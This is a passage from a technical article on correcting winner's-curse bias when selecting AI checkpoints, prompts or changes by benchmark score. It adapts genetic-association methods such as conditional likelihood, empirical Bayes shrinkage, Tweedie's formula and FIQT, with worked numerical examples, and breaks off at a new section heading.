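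The preprint also compares prompts by origin. The effective number was 2 to 4% of the raw count for prompts written by a language model, compared with 14 to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrased or mutated ones. The researchers had expected the reverse. The difference may partly reflect group size, because an effective number cannot fall below 1, which keeps small groups from having very low ratios. The lowest ratio, 1.7%, is possible only in a group of at least 59 prompts.

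Other data give similar effective numbers of candidates. When Viakhirev and colleagues scored eight configurations on the same 64 MMLU-Pro items, the luckiest configuration's score was 5.15 points too high on average, and each score had a standard error of about 6 points. Based on κ, an error of that size would be expected from about three independent configurations. On their other three language-model benchmarks, the effective number was between 2.5 and 3.6.

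The participation ratio understates the effective number of candidates in large pools. At a correlation of 0.8, it cannot exceed 1/0.8², or about 1.6, however many candidates there are, but the overstatement keeps growing as the pool does. The best score among a thousand equally good checkpoints with that correlation would overstate the winner's true performance by about 3 points, as much as the best score among eight independent ones.

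A team that has the item-by-item table can most simply use the actual number of candidates with the individual noise. It doesn't need an effective number, and combining one with the individual noise would account for similarity twice. Resampling whole items, keeping every candidate's results on each item drawn, also preserves the similarity. Xu and colleagues did this for the 173 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and estimated that the top score was 0.90 points too high. Treating the entries as 173 equally good, independent candidates would give an estimate of about 4.9 points.

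### Linkage disequilibrium

Genome scans have the same problem. People inherit chromosomes in long stretches, so variants close together tend to be inherited together. Geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium. If one variant affects a trait, its neighbors will also appear to be associated with the trait. Their estimates come from the same people, so they tend to err in the same direction, and dozens of significant variants may reflect a single signal.

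Geneticists developed their own effective numbers to decide how strict a significance test should be. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* (Cinar and Viechtbauer, 2022) reviews several formulas based on eigenvalues. The formulas generally agree when the variants are unrelated or identical, but differ when the variants are partly correlated. The table applies three of them to the 20 checkpoints, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between every pair. The last column multiplies κ of the effective number by the full standard error of 2.05 points.

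| Method | Effective number | Implied correction |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 1.5 | 0.7 points |
| Working backwards with κ, equal checkpoints | 3.0 | 1.7 points |
| Li and Ji's formula | 5.0 | 2.4 points |
| Cheverud and Nyholt's formula | 7.8 | 2.9 points |
| Gao's formula | 20 | 3.8 points |

Only the second row reproduces the expected overstatement among equal checkpoints, and it does so by construction. The three genetic formulas all give too large a correction. They were designed to limit false positives, where too high a count only makes the test stricter than necessary. In correcting a score, too high a count makes the reported figure too low. Some geneticists do use the participation ratio. *Genomic prediction using a cost-effective mid-density SNP platform in spring wheat* uses it to count independent genetic markers.

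Forde and colleagues show what can go wrong when there are few independent signals. They split the UK Biobank, a large store of genetic and health data, into two halves of about 166,000 people each. They looked for variants associated with type 2 diabetes in one half and used the estimates from the other half to stand in for the true effects. In the first half, 31 variants passed the usual significance test. The winner's curse should have made the first-half estimates for these variants too high, but 29 of the 31 had larger estimates in the second half.

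Every correction reduced the estimates, moving most of them further from the truth. The mean squared error was 0.0064 with no correction and between 0.0070 and 0.0239 with the ten corrections tested. Keeping only one variant from each group of correlated variants left two. The 31 results therefore contained only about two independent chance errors, which in this sample had made the estimates too low.

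When the halves swapped roles, 76 variants passed the test, and all had smaller estimates in the other half. Most of the corrections now helped, but these variants represented only about four signals. With so few signals, chance largely determines whether a correction helps in a particular study.

Correlation does much less harm when there are many separate signals. Forde and colleagues also simulated a million variants in blocks of 100, strongly correlated within each block, and their own correction still reduced the typical error by 15% on average. A brief further investigation suggested that corrections that use all the variants together need at least 30 independent significant signals to be reliably better than no correction. This rule of thumb comes from one kind of data, so the exact number may not carry over to benchmarks.

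### Ten or twenty related checkpoints

If we work backwards with κ, 20 equally good checkpoints with a correlation of 0.8 behave like about 3 independent candidates, and 10 behave like 2.4, both far below 30. A correction can still be right on average for such a pool, but it will often make an individual result worse, as it did for the 31 variants.

In the example, the correct adjustment is 1.2 points, but the shared noise has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. In about 28% of draws of 500 items, the winner's score would be too low despite the selection, and in about 38%, subtracting 1.2 points would make the estimate less accurate. Across all draws, the correction reduces the typical error only from about 2.3 points to 2.0. Most of the remaining error is shared noise, which the team can reduce only by using more items.

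Noise shared by all the candidates cancels out of the winner's lead over the group average, so the team can estimate that lead more precisely. It is harder to judge how much of the lead is real. With twenty scores, the team can estimate their variance only to within about a third. That uncertainty alone means it could reasonably attribute anything from 0.9 to 1.7 points of the 2.5-point lead to luck. The team can't solve this problem by assuming that closely related candidates are equally good. When Viakhirev and colleagues trained one small classifier from 16 random starting points, the true accuracies still differed by up to 2.4 points.

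Unlike geneticists who work from published summaries, the team can get the size of the individual noise directly from the item-by-item table. The genetic rule of 30 signals is therefore probably too strict for estimating the lead. It is more useful as a caution about the score itself, because all 20 checkpoints were scored on the same draw of items.

When several neighboring checkpoints top the list, their agreement is some evidence that their high scores aren't due to random variation in their answers, since each checkpoint answered separately. But it is weak evidence against a lucky choice of questions, because questions that happen to suit one checkpoint will probably suit its neighbors too.

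## Correcting a result that passed a threshold

Conditional likelihood, the first correction that geneticists widely used for genome scans, addresses threshold bias. It estimates the true effect as the value that would make the observed estimate most likely, given that the estimate passed the cut-off.

### The truncated normal likelihood

Geneticists divide each variant's estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-statistic. If μ is the true effect divided by the same standard error, z follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. Geneticists report the variant only if z is above c or below −c, where c is 5.45 for the usual p-value cut-off of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

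The reported results follow the same curve with its middle removed and the two remaining pieces scaled up so that their total probability is 1. The conditional likelihood is the height of this truncated curve at the observed z, for each possible μ:

L(μ) = φ(z − μ) / [Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)]

The numerator is the ordinary likelihood, which peaks at μ = z. The denominator is the chance that a variant with true effect μ passes the test. That chance is small when μ is near zero, so dividing by it raises the likelihood of small effects relative to large ones and moves the peak towards zero.

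Ghosh and co-authors gave the best-known version in *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans* (2008). It needs only the estimate and standard error that ordinary statistical software reports, so readers can often correct a published result without the original data. They proposed three estimators:

- The conditional maximum is the μ at which L(μ) is highest.
- The conditional mean averages all values of μ, weighted by their likelihood: ∫ μ L(μ) dμ / ∫ L(μ) dμ.
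- The third estimator is the average of the other two.

*Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* (So, Yip and Sham, 2010) describes the conditional maximum as the true effect for which results that pass the threshold would, on average, equal the observed one. It describes the conditional mean as the estimate of a Bayesian who considered every possible effect equally plausible before seeing the data. According to Forde and colleagues, the conditional maximum has the smaller error when the true effect is close to zero and the conditional mean does better further away, which is why Ghosh and co-authors suggested averaging them.

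Other geneticists used the same idea with different inputs. Zöllner and Pritchard (2007) used counts of people with and without a disease. Their algorithm estimated how common each version of a variant was and how much it affected disease risk, given that the variant had passed the test and how common the disease was. Forde and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the bias even in small studies, though it left the estimates slightly too low. Xiao and Boehnke simplified the method to two quantities, the variant's frequency in healthy people and the difference in frequency between the two groups. Their correction usually reduced the error, except for large effects that the study was almost certain to detect.

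Zhong and Prentice (2008) studied scans that test many variants in some of the participants and only the promising ones in the rest. One of their estimators estimates the true effect as the value at which half of all results that pass the threshold would exceed the observed one. Another averages this corrected estimate with the uncorrected one, using weights that depend on the gap between them and on the noise in the uncorrected estimate. This weighted average was nearly unbiased unless the study had very little chance of detecting the effect. But when that chance was low to moderate, their estimators tended to vary more from sample to sample than the uncorrected estimate.

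### Overcorrection just above the cut-off

With a cut-off of 5.45 standard errors, the conditional maximum reduces an estimate of 6.0 to 4.6 and an estimate of 5.5 to 0.4.

When the true effect is far below the cut-off, the few results that pass are nearly all just above it. When the true effect equals the cut-off, passing results lie 0.8 standard errors above it on average. An estimate of 5.5 is only 0.05 above the cut-off, so the method attributes it to a very small effect. But a variant with a large true effect also sometimes lands just above the cut-off, and the correction then removes most of a real effect. Forde and colleagues cite this overcorrection as one reason the method often did worse than no correction in their tests.

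### Replacing a model only if the new one is significantly better

Suppose a team compares a new model with its current model on the same 500 items. The standard error of the difference is 1.296 points, as for two of the checkpoints in the running example. The team has decided to switch only if the new model passes a one-sided 5% test, which requires a gain of 1.645 standard errors, or 2.13 points. The new model scores 2.5 points higher, so the team switches.

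Only gains can pass this test, so the denominator loses its second term and the likelihood becomes φ(z − μ)/Φ(μ − c). It is highest where

z = μ + φ(c − μ)/Φ(μ − c)

The right-hand side is the average result among those that pass. The observed gain is 1.93 standard errors, and μ = −1.345 solves the equation. With that value, c − μ is 2.99, the fraction is 0.004567/0.001395 = 3.27, and the sum is 1.93. One standard error is 1.296 points, so the corrected estimate for a measured gain of 2.5 points is a loss of 1.7 points.

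If the two models were equally good, the gains that passed the threshold would average 2.7 points. The observed gain is smaller, so the method gives a negative estimate, meaning the new model is worse. The same happens for every observed gain between 2.13 and about 2.7 points. The table compares this one-sided rule with the genetic formula, which would suit a team that reported large losses as well as large gains.

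| Measured gain | Conditional maximum, only gains can pass | Conditional maximum, gains and losses can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 points | −22 points | 0.7 points |
| 2.5 points | −1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 3.0 points | 1.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 4.0 points | 3.7 points | 3.7 points |
| 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |

The two-sided formula never turns a gain into a loss, because a much worse model would usually show up as a significant loss. Under the one-sided rule, a much worse model almost never passes, and when it does, it passes narrowly. The one-sided correction therefore treats a narrow pass as evidence that the model is much worse. A team that copied the genetic formula without changing the denominator would get 0.9 points, which is plausible but assumes a two-sided rule that the team didn't use.

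The other estimators also allow for the cut-off, and they show that a narrow pass is weak evidence of a real gain. For the same 2.5-point gain, Zhong and Prentice's median-based estimator gives a loss of 0.4 points, the conditional mean a loss of 5.8, and the average of the conditional mean and maximum a loss of 3.8. The conditional mean is so low because it starts from the assumption that a loss of 20 points is as plausible as a gain of 1 point. A 95% confidence interval that allows for the cut-off runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 4.6.

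The loss of 1.7 points is not good evidence that the new model is worse. A model that much worse would pass the test only about once in 700 attempts, but the calculation leaves this out because it assumes the model passed. The team could account for this by using what it knows about how much new models usually differ from old ones.

### How much bad candidates exaggerate when they pass

Threshold bias is most severe for candidates that should have failed. In Hu and Tang's example, a change that is truly worse by one standard error looks like an improvement only if luck raises its score by more than one standard error, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases, luck adds an average of φ(1)/(1 − Φ(1)) = 0.242/0.159, or about 1.53 standard errors, which is their figure. If the standard error is 1.3 points, a change like this that passes appears to be 0.7 points better on average when it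 is 1.3 points worse, an overstatement of 2.0 points.

With the stricter cut-off of 2.13 points, the same model passes only 0.4% of the time, but when it passes, the result overstates it by an average of 3.8 points. A stricter test accepts fewer bad changes but exaggerates each of them more. A team that judges the test by the reported gains of accepted changes could easily miss that fewer bad changes are passing, because those gains get larger even when the changes are useless.

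### Adding up the gains from launched changes

Companies that run online experiments, in which random groups of users see different versions of a product, often add up the measured effects of all the changes they launched. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, estimate the bias in such totals. The same bias arises when an AI team adds up the measured gains from a year of accepted changes to a prompt or a training recipe.

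The expected bias in the total follows from the truncated curve. A change with true effect μ passes with probability Φ(μ − c), and if it passes, its overstatement averages σφ(c − μ)/Φ(μ − c), where σ is the standard error. Multiplying the two gives σφ(c − μ), each change's average contribution to the bias. The expected bias is the sum of these contributions over every change the company tested, including those it never launched.

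Suppose the team tests 20 changes that have no effect, with a standard error of 1.3 points and a cut-off of 2.13 points. Each change adds 1.296 × 0.103, or 0.13 points, to the total gain the team can expect to claim. On average, the team launches one change and claims a total gain of 2.7 points, which is entirely due to luck.

This correction is much more stable than conditional likelihood. A change can never add more than 0.4 standard errors to the correction, because the formula weights a bad change's exaggeration by its probability of passing. But the formula requires the true effects. If the team uses the measured effects instead, their noise makes the correction too large in this example, at about 3.7 points instead of 2.7.

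*Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, proves that if the company's beliefs about the typical effects of its features are right, Bayesian estimates for the launched features add up to an unbiased total, even though the company launched only those that passed. In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman answered a question about similar work at Airbnb and also recommended a model that estimates all the effects together. Both methods use the other experiments to judge which effects are plausible, which conditional likelihood does not do.

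### Conditioning on having ranked first

A team that keeps the best of 20 checkpoints has no fixed cut-off, but the winner had to beat the runner-up. The economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey use this fact in *Inference on Winners* (2024). One of their examples is JOBSTART, a US trial of job-training programs for high-school dropouts. The programs had small and statistically insignificant effects on earnings at 12 of the 13 sites and a large effect at the other.

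If the candidates' errors are independent, the runner-up's score serves as the cut-off. The winner's score then follows a normal curve truncated at the runner-up's score, and the team can estimate the winner's true accuracy as the value at which half of all winning scores would exceed the observed one. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The same truncated curve gives a conditional confidence interval, which contains the winner's true accuracy in 95% of the tests that this candidate wins.

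Shared noise moves the cut-off. With a correlation of 0.8, if a checkpoint scored 1 point lower through bad luck, its rivals would tend to score 0.8 points lower too, so its lead would shrink by only 0.2 points. A winner at 72.5% with a lead of 0.2 points would therefore have lost that lead only if its own score had fallen to 71.5%, which is the right cut-off. The table shows the results for three possible leads in the running example, where one item is worth 0.2 points.

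| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Corrected score | 95% conditional interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 item | 70.2% | 57% to 76% |
| 3 items | 72.3% | 67% to 77% |
| 10 items | 72.5% | 68% to 77% |

When the winner leads by ten items, luck is very unlikely to have decided the ranking, and the conditional interval is the same as the ordinary one. When it leads by one item, the conditional interval is more than twice as wide, because a score that barely won is consistent with a much worse checkpoint that needed a lot of luck to win. The same is true of a gain just above a fixed cut-off. Checkpoints from one training run often have close rivals, so the conditional interval will often be too wide to be useful.

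The hybrid interval limits how far the conditional interval can stretch. The team first calculates a band around every score, wide enough that there is a 99.5% probability that all 20 bands contain the true accuracies. It then calculates the conditional interval, assuming also that the winner's true accuracy lies within its band. The chance that a band fails takes up part of the 5% error rate, and the conditional step uses the rest. Even a rough calculation that ignores the correlation gives a band of 7.5 points either side of each score, so the lower end of the hybrid interval can't fall below 65%, compared with 57% in the table.

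When the winner is far ahead, the hybrid interval is close to the ordinary one, while the wide band stays wide. Its guarantee is weaker, however. The hybrid interval is right at least 95% of the time over all tests, but not necessarily among the tests won by one particular checkpoint.

### Sensitivity to the rule and the standard error

These corrections assume that the team fixed its rule in advance and that whoever makes the correction knows it. If the team would in fact have accepted any gain above 1.9 points, the estimate for the 2.5-point gain changes from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.2. Few teams know their own cut-off that precisely, especially if they also consider cost, speed or how the answers read.

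The correction also requires an accurate standard error. A standard error of 1.2 points instead of 1.3 would also turn the loss of 1.7 points into a gain of 0.2. The team estimates the standard error from the roughly 42 items on which the models disagree, and with so few items an error of 8% is typical. The result also depends on the errors following a normal curve well beyond the cut-off, because the conditional maximum attributed the 2.5-point gain to luck of more than three standard errors. A normal curve that fits the errors well near its center may not fit them that far out.

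Finally, the corrections assume that the team has accounted for every selection. Hu and Tang note that a test's stated error rate holds only for a candidate fixed in advance and scored on fresh items. If the team first picks the best of 20 equally good checkpoints and then compares it with an equally good current model, the winner passes the 5% test about a third of the time. To correct the winner's gain, the team would have to condition on both its being picked and its passing the test, which means using whichever of the two required the higher score. Reusing the same items for later decisions would add more selections to account for.

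## Shrinking every estimate towards the group

Conditional likelihood corrects each candidate's score separately. A team with 20 scores can instead use all of them to judge how much its checkpoints really differ. The winner's lead is probably luck if the scores vary no more than noise alone would make them vary, but most of it is probably real if they vary much more than that.

A Bayesian estimate combines a measurement with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each possible true value was before the measurement. An empirical Bayes method estimates the prior from the whole group of measurements, then uses it to correct each one.

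### The shrinkage factor

Suppose the checkpoints' true accuracies follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and each score contains individual noise with standard deviation e. Let d be a checkpoint's true distance from the group average and η its individual noise, so its measured distance is d + η. Shared noise cancels out of these distances.

Because d and η are independent, the measured distance has variance s² + e², and its covariance with d is s². When two quantities follow bell curves together, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance. Therefore:

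expected true distance = s² / (s² + e²) × measured distance

The fraction is the shrinkage factor, the true variance divided by the total variance. In the running example it is 1/(1 + 0.84), or 0.54, so the winner keeps about 1.4 points of its 2.5-point lead and its score shrinks from 72.5% to 71.4%. The same rule raises low scores, so a checkpoint that scored 68.0% gets an estimate of 68.9%.

The factor depends on the number of test items. This table shows what a team should expect for the best of 20 checkpoints, with the true spread fixed at 1 point.

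| Test items | Individual noise | Shrinkage factor | Winner's measured lead | Lead after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.83 points | 0.23 | 3.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 500 | 0.92 points | 0.54 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 2,000 | 0.46 points | 0.83 | 2.1 points | 1.7 points |

With fewer items the winner appears to be further ahead, but less of its lead is real.

The formula doesn't include the number of candidates or the fact that this checkpoint won. If the prior is right, the shrunken estimate already takes all the scores into account, and the scores determine which checkpoint came first, so knowing that a checkpoint won adds no information. Hu and Tang use this argument to prove their formula for the winner's overstatement. A winner picked from 200 checkpoints is shrunk by the same factor as one picked from 20, but its score is usually further above the group average, so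 the correction is usually larger.

A team that has lost count of its candidates can therefore still use the method, provided the scores it kept are representative. If it kept only the good scores, both the average and the spread will be wrong.

### Estimating the true spread

The team doesn't know s, but it can estimate it from the scores:

1. Calculate the variance of the scores around their average. In the example this is 1.84.
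2. Calculate the variance of the individual noise from the item-by-item results, which gives 0.84.
3. Subtract the second from the first. The remainder, 1.0, estimates the true variance. If it is negative, use zero.
4. Divide the remainder by the variance of the scores to get the shrinkage factor.

The second step must leave out shared noise. The full standard error of 2.05 points gives a variance of 4.2, which is larger than the total variance of the scores. A team that subtracted 4.2 would conclude that the checkpoints don't differ and would shrink every score to 70.0%. Hu and Tang subtracted too much noise in this way when they estimated the priors for one of their experiments, and they point out the error in their paper.

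The beta-binomial model, a common empirical Bayes method for counts of right answers, has the same weakness. Its basic form assumes that the checkpoints' answers are independent, which implies that noise alone would spread the scores by about 2 points. Xu and colleagues compared four corrections on simulated leaderboards, including a beta-binomial estimate, and report that their own resampling method generally performed well.

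If the score is an average over several benchmarks, the team must calculate the noise for that average. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined five fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model on a mathematics test with 1,319 items and a general knowledge test with 14,042. Both tests had equal weight, so the mathematics test, which was noisier because it was smaller, caused about 91% of the sampling variance in the average score. The typical correlation between two versions was 0.89 when Yang and Chen pooled all the items, but only 0.46 for the average score. A team that used the pooled figure would put individual noise at 11% of the noise variance instead of 54%, and would shrink the winner's lead far too little.

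The estimated spread is also imprecise when there are few candidates. If the example's assumptions hold, the estimated true variance is zero in about 2% of groups of 20 checkpoints, 10% of groups of ten and 23% of groups of five. In those cases, the method treats the whole lead as luck even though the checkpoints differ.

Geneticists use the same factor. Jiang and Yu (2016), in *Power estimation and sample size determination for replication studies*, assume that some variants have exactly zero effect and that the effects of the rest follow a bell curve centered on zero. They estimate the share with no effect from the large p-values, because variants with no effect have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and few other variants have large ones. They estimate the spread of the real effects from the z-statistics. The squared z-statistics would average 1 if no variant had any effect, so a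 higher average indicates real effects.

Jiang and Yu needed the correction to plan follow-up studies. For six diseases, the corrected effects were smaller than the uncorrected ones, so detecting them required larger samples.

Their method also gives an interval. If the team knew the shrinkage factor exactly, the winner's true lead would have an expected value of 1.4 points and a standard deviation of 0.7. To allow for uncertainty about the factor, Jiang and Yu repeatedly resample the z-statistics, re-estimate the spread each time, and draw possible true effects from the posterior distribution given the new prior and the measured effect. The final interval comes from all these draws. Allowing for uncertainty about the factor matters more with 20 checkpoints than with a million variants.

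### Tweedie's formula

The shrinkage factor assumes that true values follow a bell curve. Tweedie's formula doesn't need that assumption. The statistician Bradley Efron examined its strengths and limits in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), which credits Robbins with first reporting it in 1956. For a z-statistic with a true mean of μ, the formula is

E(μ | z) = z + d/dz ln p(z)

Here p(z) is the density of the observed z-statistics, a smooth version of their histogram. The correction is the slope of log p(z). The formula doesn't contain the distribution of the true effects.

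To see why, write π(μ) for that unknown distribution. The density of observed values averages the noise curve over all possible true values:

p(z) = ∫ φ(z − μ) π(μ) dμ

Differentiating φ(z − μ) with respect to z multiplies it by (μ − z). The ratio p′(z)/p(z), which is the slope of ln p(z), is therefore the average of μ − z among all cases with the observed z. Adding z gives the average of μ.

Where the density falls steeply, many more candidates lie just below z than just above it. An estimate of z is then more likely to come from a weaker candidate with good luck than from a stronger one with bad luck, so the formula lowers the estimate.

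For a score x measured in points, the slope has to be multiplied by the noise variance:

expected true value = x + e² × d/dx ln p(x)

If the scores follow a bell curve, this reproduces the shrinkage factor. In the example, the slope at 72.5 is −2.5/1.84, or −1.36 per point. Multiplying by 0.84 gives a reduction of 1.1 points, so the estimate is again 71.4%.

Ferguson and co-authors adapted the formula to genome scans in *Empirical Bayes Correction for the Winner's Curse in Genetic Association Studies* (2013). Forde and colleagues describe how they estimate the density:

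1. Sort the z-statistics and divide their range into bins of equal width.
2. Count the z-statistics in each bin.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts by Poisson regression, a standard method for modeling counts. The curve is a natural cubic spline, which joins cubic pieces smoothly and is straight at both ends.
4. Choose how flexible the curve is with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.
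5. Take the logarithm of the fitted curve, calculate its slope at each z-statistic, and add that slope to the z-statistic.

If the density were known exactly, no other method would have a lower mean squared error over all the variants. Unlike conditional likelihood, the correction doesn't depend on the significance threshold, so a geneticist can change the threshold without changing the estimates. Another genetic method, *SumVg*, uses Tweedie's formula to estimate how much of a trait's variation all the variants in a scan explain together.

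### Too few scores near the winner

The formula is least reliable for the top candidates because it depends on the slope of the density around their estimates, where there are few others. Even in a scan of a million variants, only a handful of z-statistics may fall in the last few bins. Forde and colleagues note that other methods can therefore do better for large effects, although empirical Bayes did better for small ones.

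Ferguson and co-authors dealt with the problem by combining their estimate with the one from conditional likelihood, with weights that depend on the widths of the two methods' 95% intervals. Forde and colleagues found combining two such different methods unappealing and instead tried five ways of stabilizing the curve. One makes the logarithm of the density a straight line beyond the ten highest and ten lowest z-statistics. Another limits the curve to seven parameters. Two use a different kind of spline, with different assumptions about how much the counts vary, and the last forces the density to fall steadily towards the tails.

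None of these adjustments makes the method practical for 20 checkpoints. The first replaces the curve with straight lines at the ten highest and ten lowest scores, which here would be the whole curve. A standard implementation divides the range into 120 bins, and 20 scores would leave at least 100 of them empty.

Wider bins don't help much. Suppose the team uses one-point bins and finds four checkpoints between 71% and 72% and one between 72% and 73%. The slope of the log density between these bins is ln(1/4), or −1.39, so Tweedie's formula subtracts about 1.2 points from the winner's score. If one of the four had scored slightly higher, the counts would be three and two, and the formula would subtract only 0.3 points. If the lower bin held one checkpoint and the upper bin two, the formula would add 0.6 points.

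With a few dozen candidates, the team has to assume a shape for the density. The bell curve is the simplest choice, since it needs only an average and a spread, but it suits many model pools poorly. A pool of checkpoints or prompts often has a long tail of bad candidates and no matching tail of exceptionally good ones. A genome scan is more symmetric, with roughly as many negative effects as positive ones, because a variant's sign depends only on which version the geneticist counts.

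A few bad candidates can nearly eliminate the correction. Suppose three of the 20 checkpoints come from early in training and score about 60%, while the other 17 vary around 70% as before. The average falls to 68.5%, and the variance of the scores rises from 1.84 to about 15. The shrinkage factor rises to 0.94, so the winner's score shrinks only from 72.5% to 72.3%. But the three bad checkpoints had no chance of winning, and their scores don't help estimate how much the good ones differ.

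The team can exclude checkpoints for reasons independent of their scores, such as a failed run or a very early save. Dropping checkpoints only because they scored lowest would make the remaining ones look more alike than they are, which would shrink the winner's estimate too much.

### The false-discovery-rate method (FIQT)

Bigdeli, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *A simple yet accurate correction for winner's curse*, proposed a method that doesn't need to estimate a density. They noticed that two standard adjustments resemble each other. Correcting for the winner's curse moves z-statistics towards zero. Correcting for multiple tests moves p-values towards 1, and a p-value of 1 corresponds to a z-statistic of zero. They therefore use the second adjustment in place of the first. They call the method FDR Inverse Quantile Transformation, or FIQT, and it has two steps:

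1. Adjust the p-values for the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of false positives among the results that someone declares significant. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and multiply the one in position i by m/i. If a later value in the list is now smaller than an earlier one, lower the earlier one to match.
2. Convert each adjusted p-value, p*, back to a z-statistic with the formula Φ⁻¹(1 − p*/2), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, and restore the original sign. Multiplying by the standard error gives the corrected effect.

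In simulated genome scans, FIQT had a lower mean squared error than empirical Bayes when there were many real effects and the samples were large. Its bias was often larger, but its estimates varied less. It was also thousands of times faster than the most accurate empirical Bayes version, which split the variants into 100 interleaved sets to reduce the effect of linkage disequilibrium.

Bigdeli and colleagues then tried to predict the results of a real study. An early scan for schizophrenia had found 11 significant regions of the genome. They applied FIQT to its results and doubled the corrected z-statistics to allow for a study four times as large. They predicted 46 significant regions, and 34 of these overlapped regions that the larger study found. However, 18 of the 34 lay in one stretch of chromosome 6 where the early scan had already found several signals, so the other 16 are a better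 test of the method.

FIQT works with any number of candidates, so it seems to suit a small pool of models. But it depends on the null value, the value a candidate has when there is no effect. Zero is a natural target for genetic variants because most have effects near zero, but none of the checkpoints could plausibly have an accuracy of zero.

FIQT hardly corrects raw accuracies. The winner's score of 72.5% is 35 standard errors above zero, so its p-value is so small that multiplying it by 20 barely changes the z-statistic, and the score falls only to 72.3%. With 600 items, the z-statistic would exceed 37. Forde and colleagues explain that FIQT leaves z-statistics that large unadjusted because the software has trouble with p-values so close to zero.

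FIQT makes more sense for gains over a baseline, where zero means no improvement. Suppose the team's current model scored 70.0% on the same items, and the best checkpoint's gain is 2.5 points, with a standard error of 1.3 points and a p-value of 0.054. Suppose also that the checkpoints' gains are spread symmetrically around zero, so the worst one loses 2.5 points. These two checkpoints share the smallest p-value, and the adjustment multiplies it by 20/2 to get 0.54, which converts back to a gain of 0.8 points. The shrinkage factor reduces the same gain to 1.4 points. FIQT corrects more here because an adjustment for multiple tests is designed to limit false positives, not to estimate how much the candidates really differ.

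Bad candidates also distort FIQT. If five of the weaker checkpoints, including the weakest, had collapsed to 50%, they would have the five smallest p-values. The winner would move to sixth place, and the adjustment would multiply its p-value by 20/6 instead of 20/2. Its corrected gain would rise from 0.8 points to 1.7. Five broken checkpoints don't make it more likely that the best one is a real improvement, whereas in genetics strong negative effects are a reason to expect strong positive ones too.

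### Hu and Tang's selection model

Hu and Tang's model describes gains over an AI system's current version. If candidate k has a true gain of Δₖ, its measured gain is

measured gain = Δₖ + c + ηₖ

As before, c is the shared error and ηₖ is the individual noise. The true gains follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. Subtracting the current version's score removes the effect of an easy or hard set of items, but it also adds the current version's luck to every comparison. If the current version was unlucky on these items, every candidate looks better than it is. Yang and Chen point out that even if all models' scores were independent, their gains over the same comparison model would have a correlation of 0.5.

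The best estimate of a candidate's true gain has three parts:

expected true gain = μ + h²(gain − average gain) + g(average gain − μ)

The first factor, h² = s²/(s² + e²), is the shrinkage factor from above, and it applies to the candidate's lead over its group. The second factor applies to the group as a whole. If K is the number of candidates and C the variance of the shared error, then

g = s² / (s² + e² + KC)

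In the example, the current model's luck has the same variance as a checkpoint's, 0.84, so g is 1/(1.84 + 20 × 0.84), or about 0.05. Suppose the team knows from past projects that checkpoints like these are, on average, no better than the current model, so μ is zero. If the 20 checkpoints still score 1 point higher on average, the formula attributes about 95% of that point to error, nearly all of it shared by the 20 comparisons. The true gains of 20 checkpoints should average close to μ, so the current model's bad luck is a much more likely explanation than a real improvement.

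The winner has a measured gain of 3.5 points and leads the group by 2.5. The formula reduces the gain to 1.4 points. Without outside information about μ, the team could shrink only the lead, and its estimate would be 2.4 points. The 1.4 estimate is only as accurate as the team's value for μ, which the formula treats as exact. Hu and Tang estimated μ and s from separate pilot runs that scored every candidate on a large set of items.

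### The split-sample check

Hu and Tang checked the shrinkage of the lead on the self-rewritten instructions described earlier. They had scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items. They split these items at random 200 times in each of the nine settings, using 8 to 256 items as the selection set and the rest to measure true performance.

When Hu and Tang assumed that the true gains followed a bell curve, the predicted share of the winner's lead that survived differed from the observed share by 0.064 on average. The difference fell to 0.034 when they used the actual distribution of held-out gains. In most settings, most rewrites after the first round made the instructions worse, and the actual distribution includes the few catastrophic ones, which a bell curve fits poorly.

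Both figures use the held-out results to set the model's inputs. They show that the model describes selection well, but a team choosing a checkpoint wouldn't have those results. So Hu and Tang also estimated the shrinkage factor using only the results a running system would have had at the time. They took the individual noise from the item-by-item results and subtracted it from the spread within each group, as in the steps above.

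These estimates differed from the observed share by 0.10 on average, which was accurate enough to remove most of the bias. With 16 items, the winners' measured leads were too large by 5.0 points on average. After shrinkage, the average lead was within 0.6 points of the held-out average.

Individual estimates were much less reliable. With 16 items, the factor estimated from a single run had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21. If the winner appears to lead by 10 points, the corrected lead is typically off by 1 to 2 points. The estimates also tended to be too high where the candidates barely differed. The estimated true variance would often be slightly negative there, but the method replaces negative values with zero, which raises the average estimate above the true value.

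### Error that all the candidates share

Shrinkage within a group corrects the winner's lead over the average, but it can't correct the average, which still contains all the shared noise.

In the running example, reporting each candidate's gain over the current model instead of its accuracy reduces the standard deviation of the shared error from 1.8 points to 0.9, because the effect of easy or hard items cancels. The error from the current model's luck remains, and adding candidates does not reduce it, because the team compares them all with the same current-model score.

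In Hu and Tang's complete loops, which reused the same items for many decisions, shrinkage reduced the average overstatement of the final gain from 10.8 points to 0.7 with 16 items. But the typical error of a single reported gain fell only from 15.5 points to 10.7. With the simplest rule, which accepts any measured improvement, the average error after shrinkage ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 too high in individual settings. Shrinkage removed too much where the early gains were large and real, and too little where the error was common to all the candidates.

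## Measuring the bias by resampling

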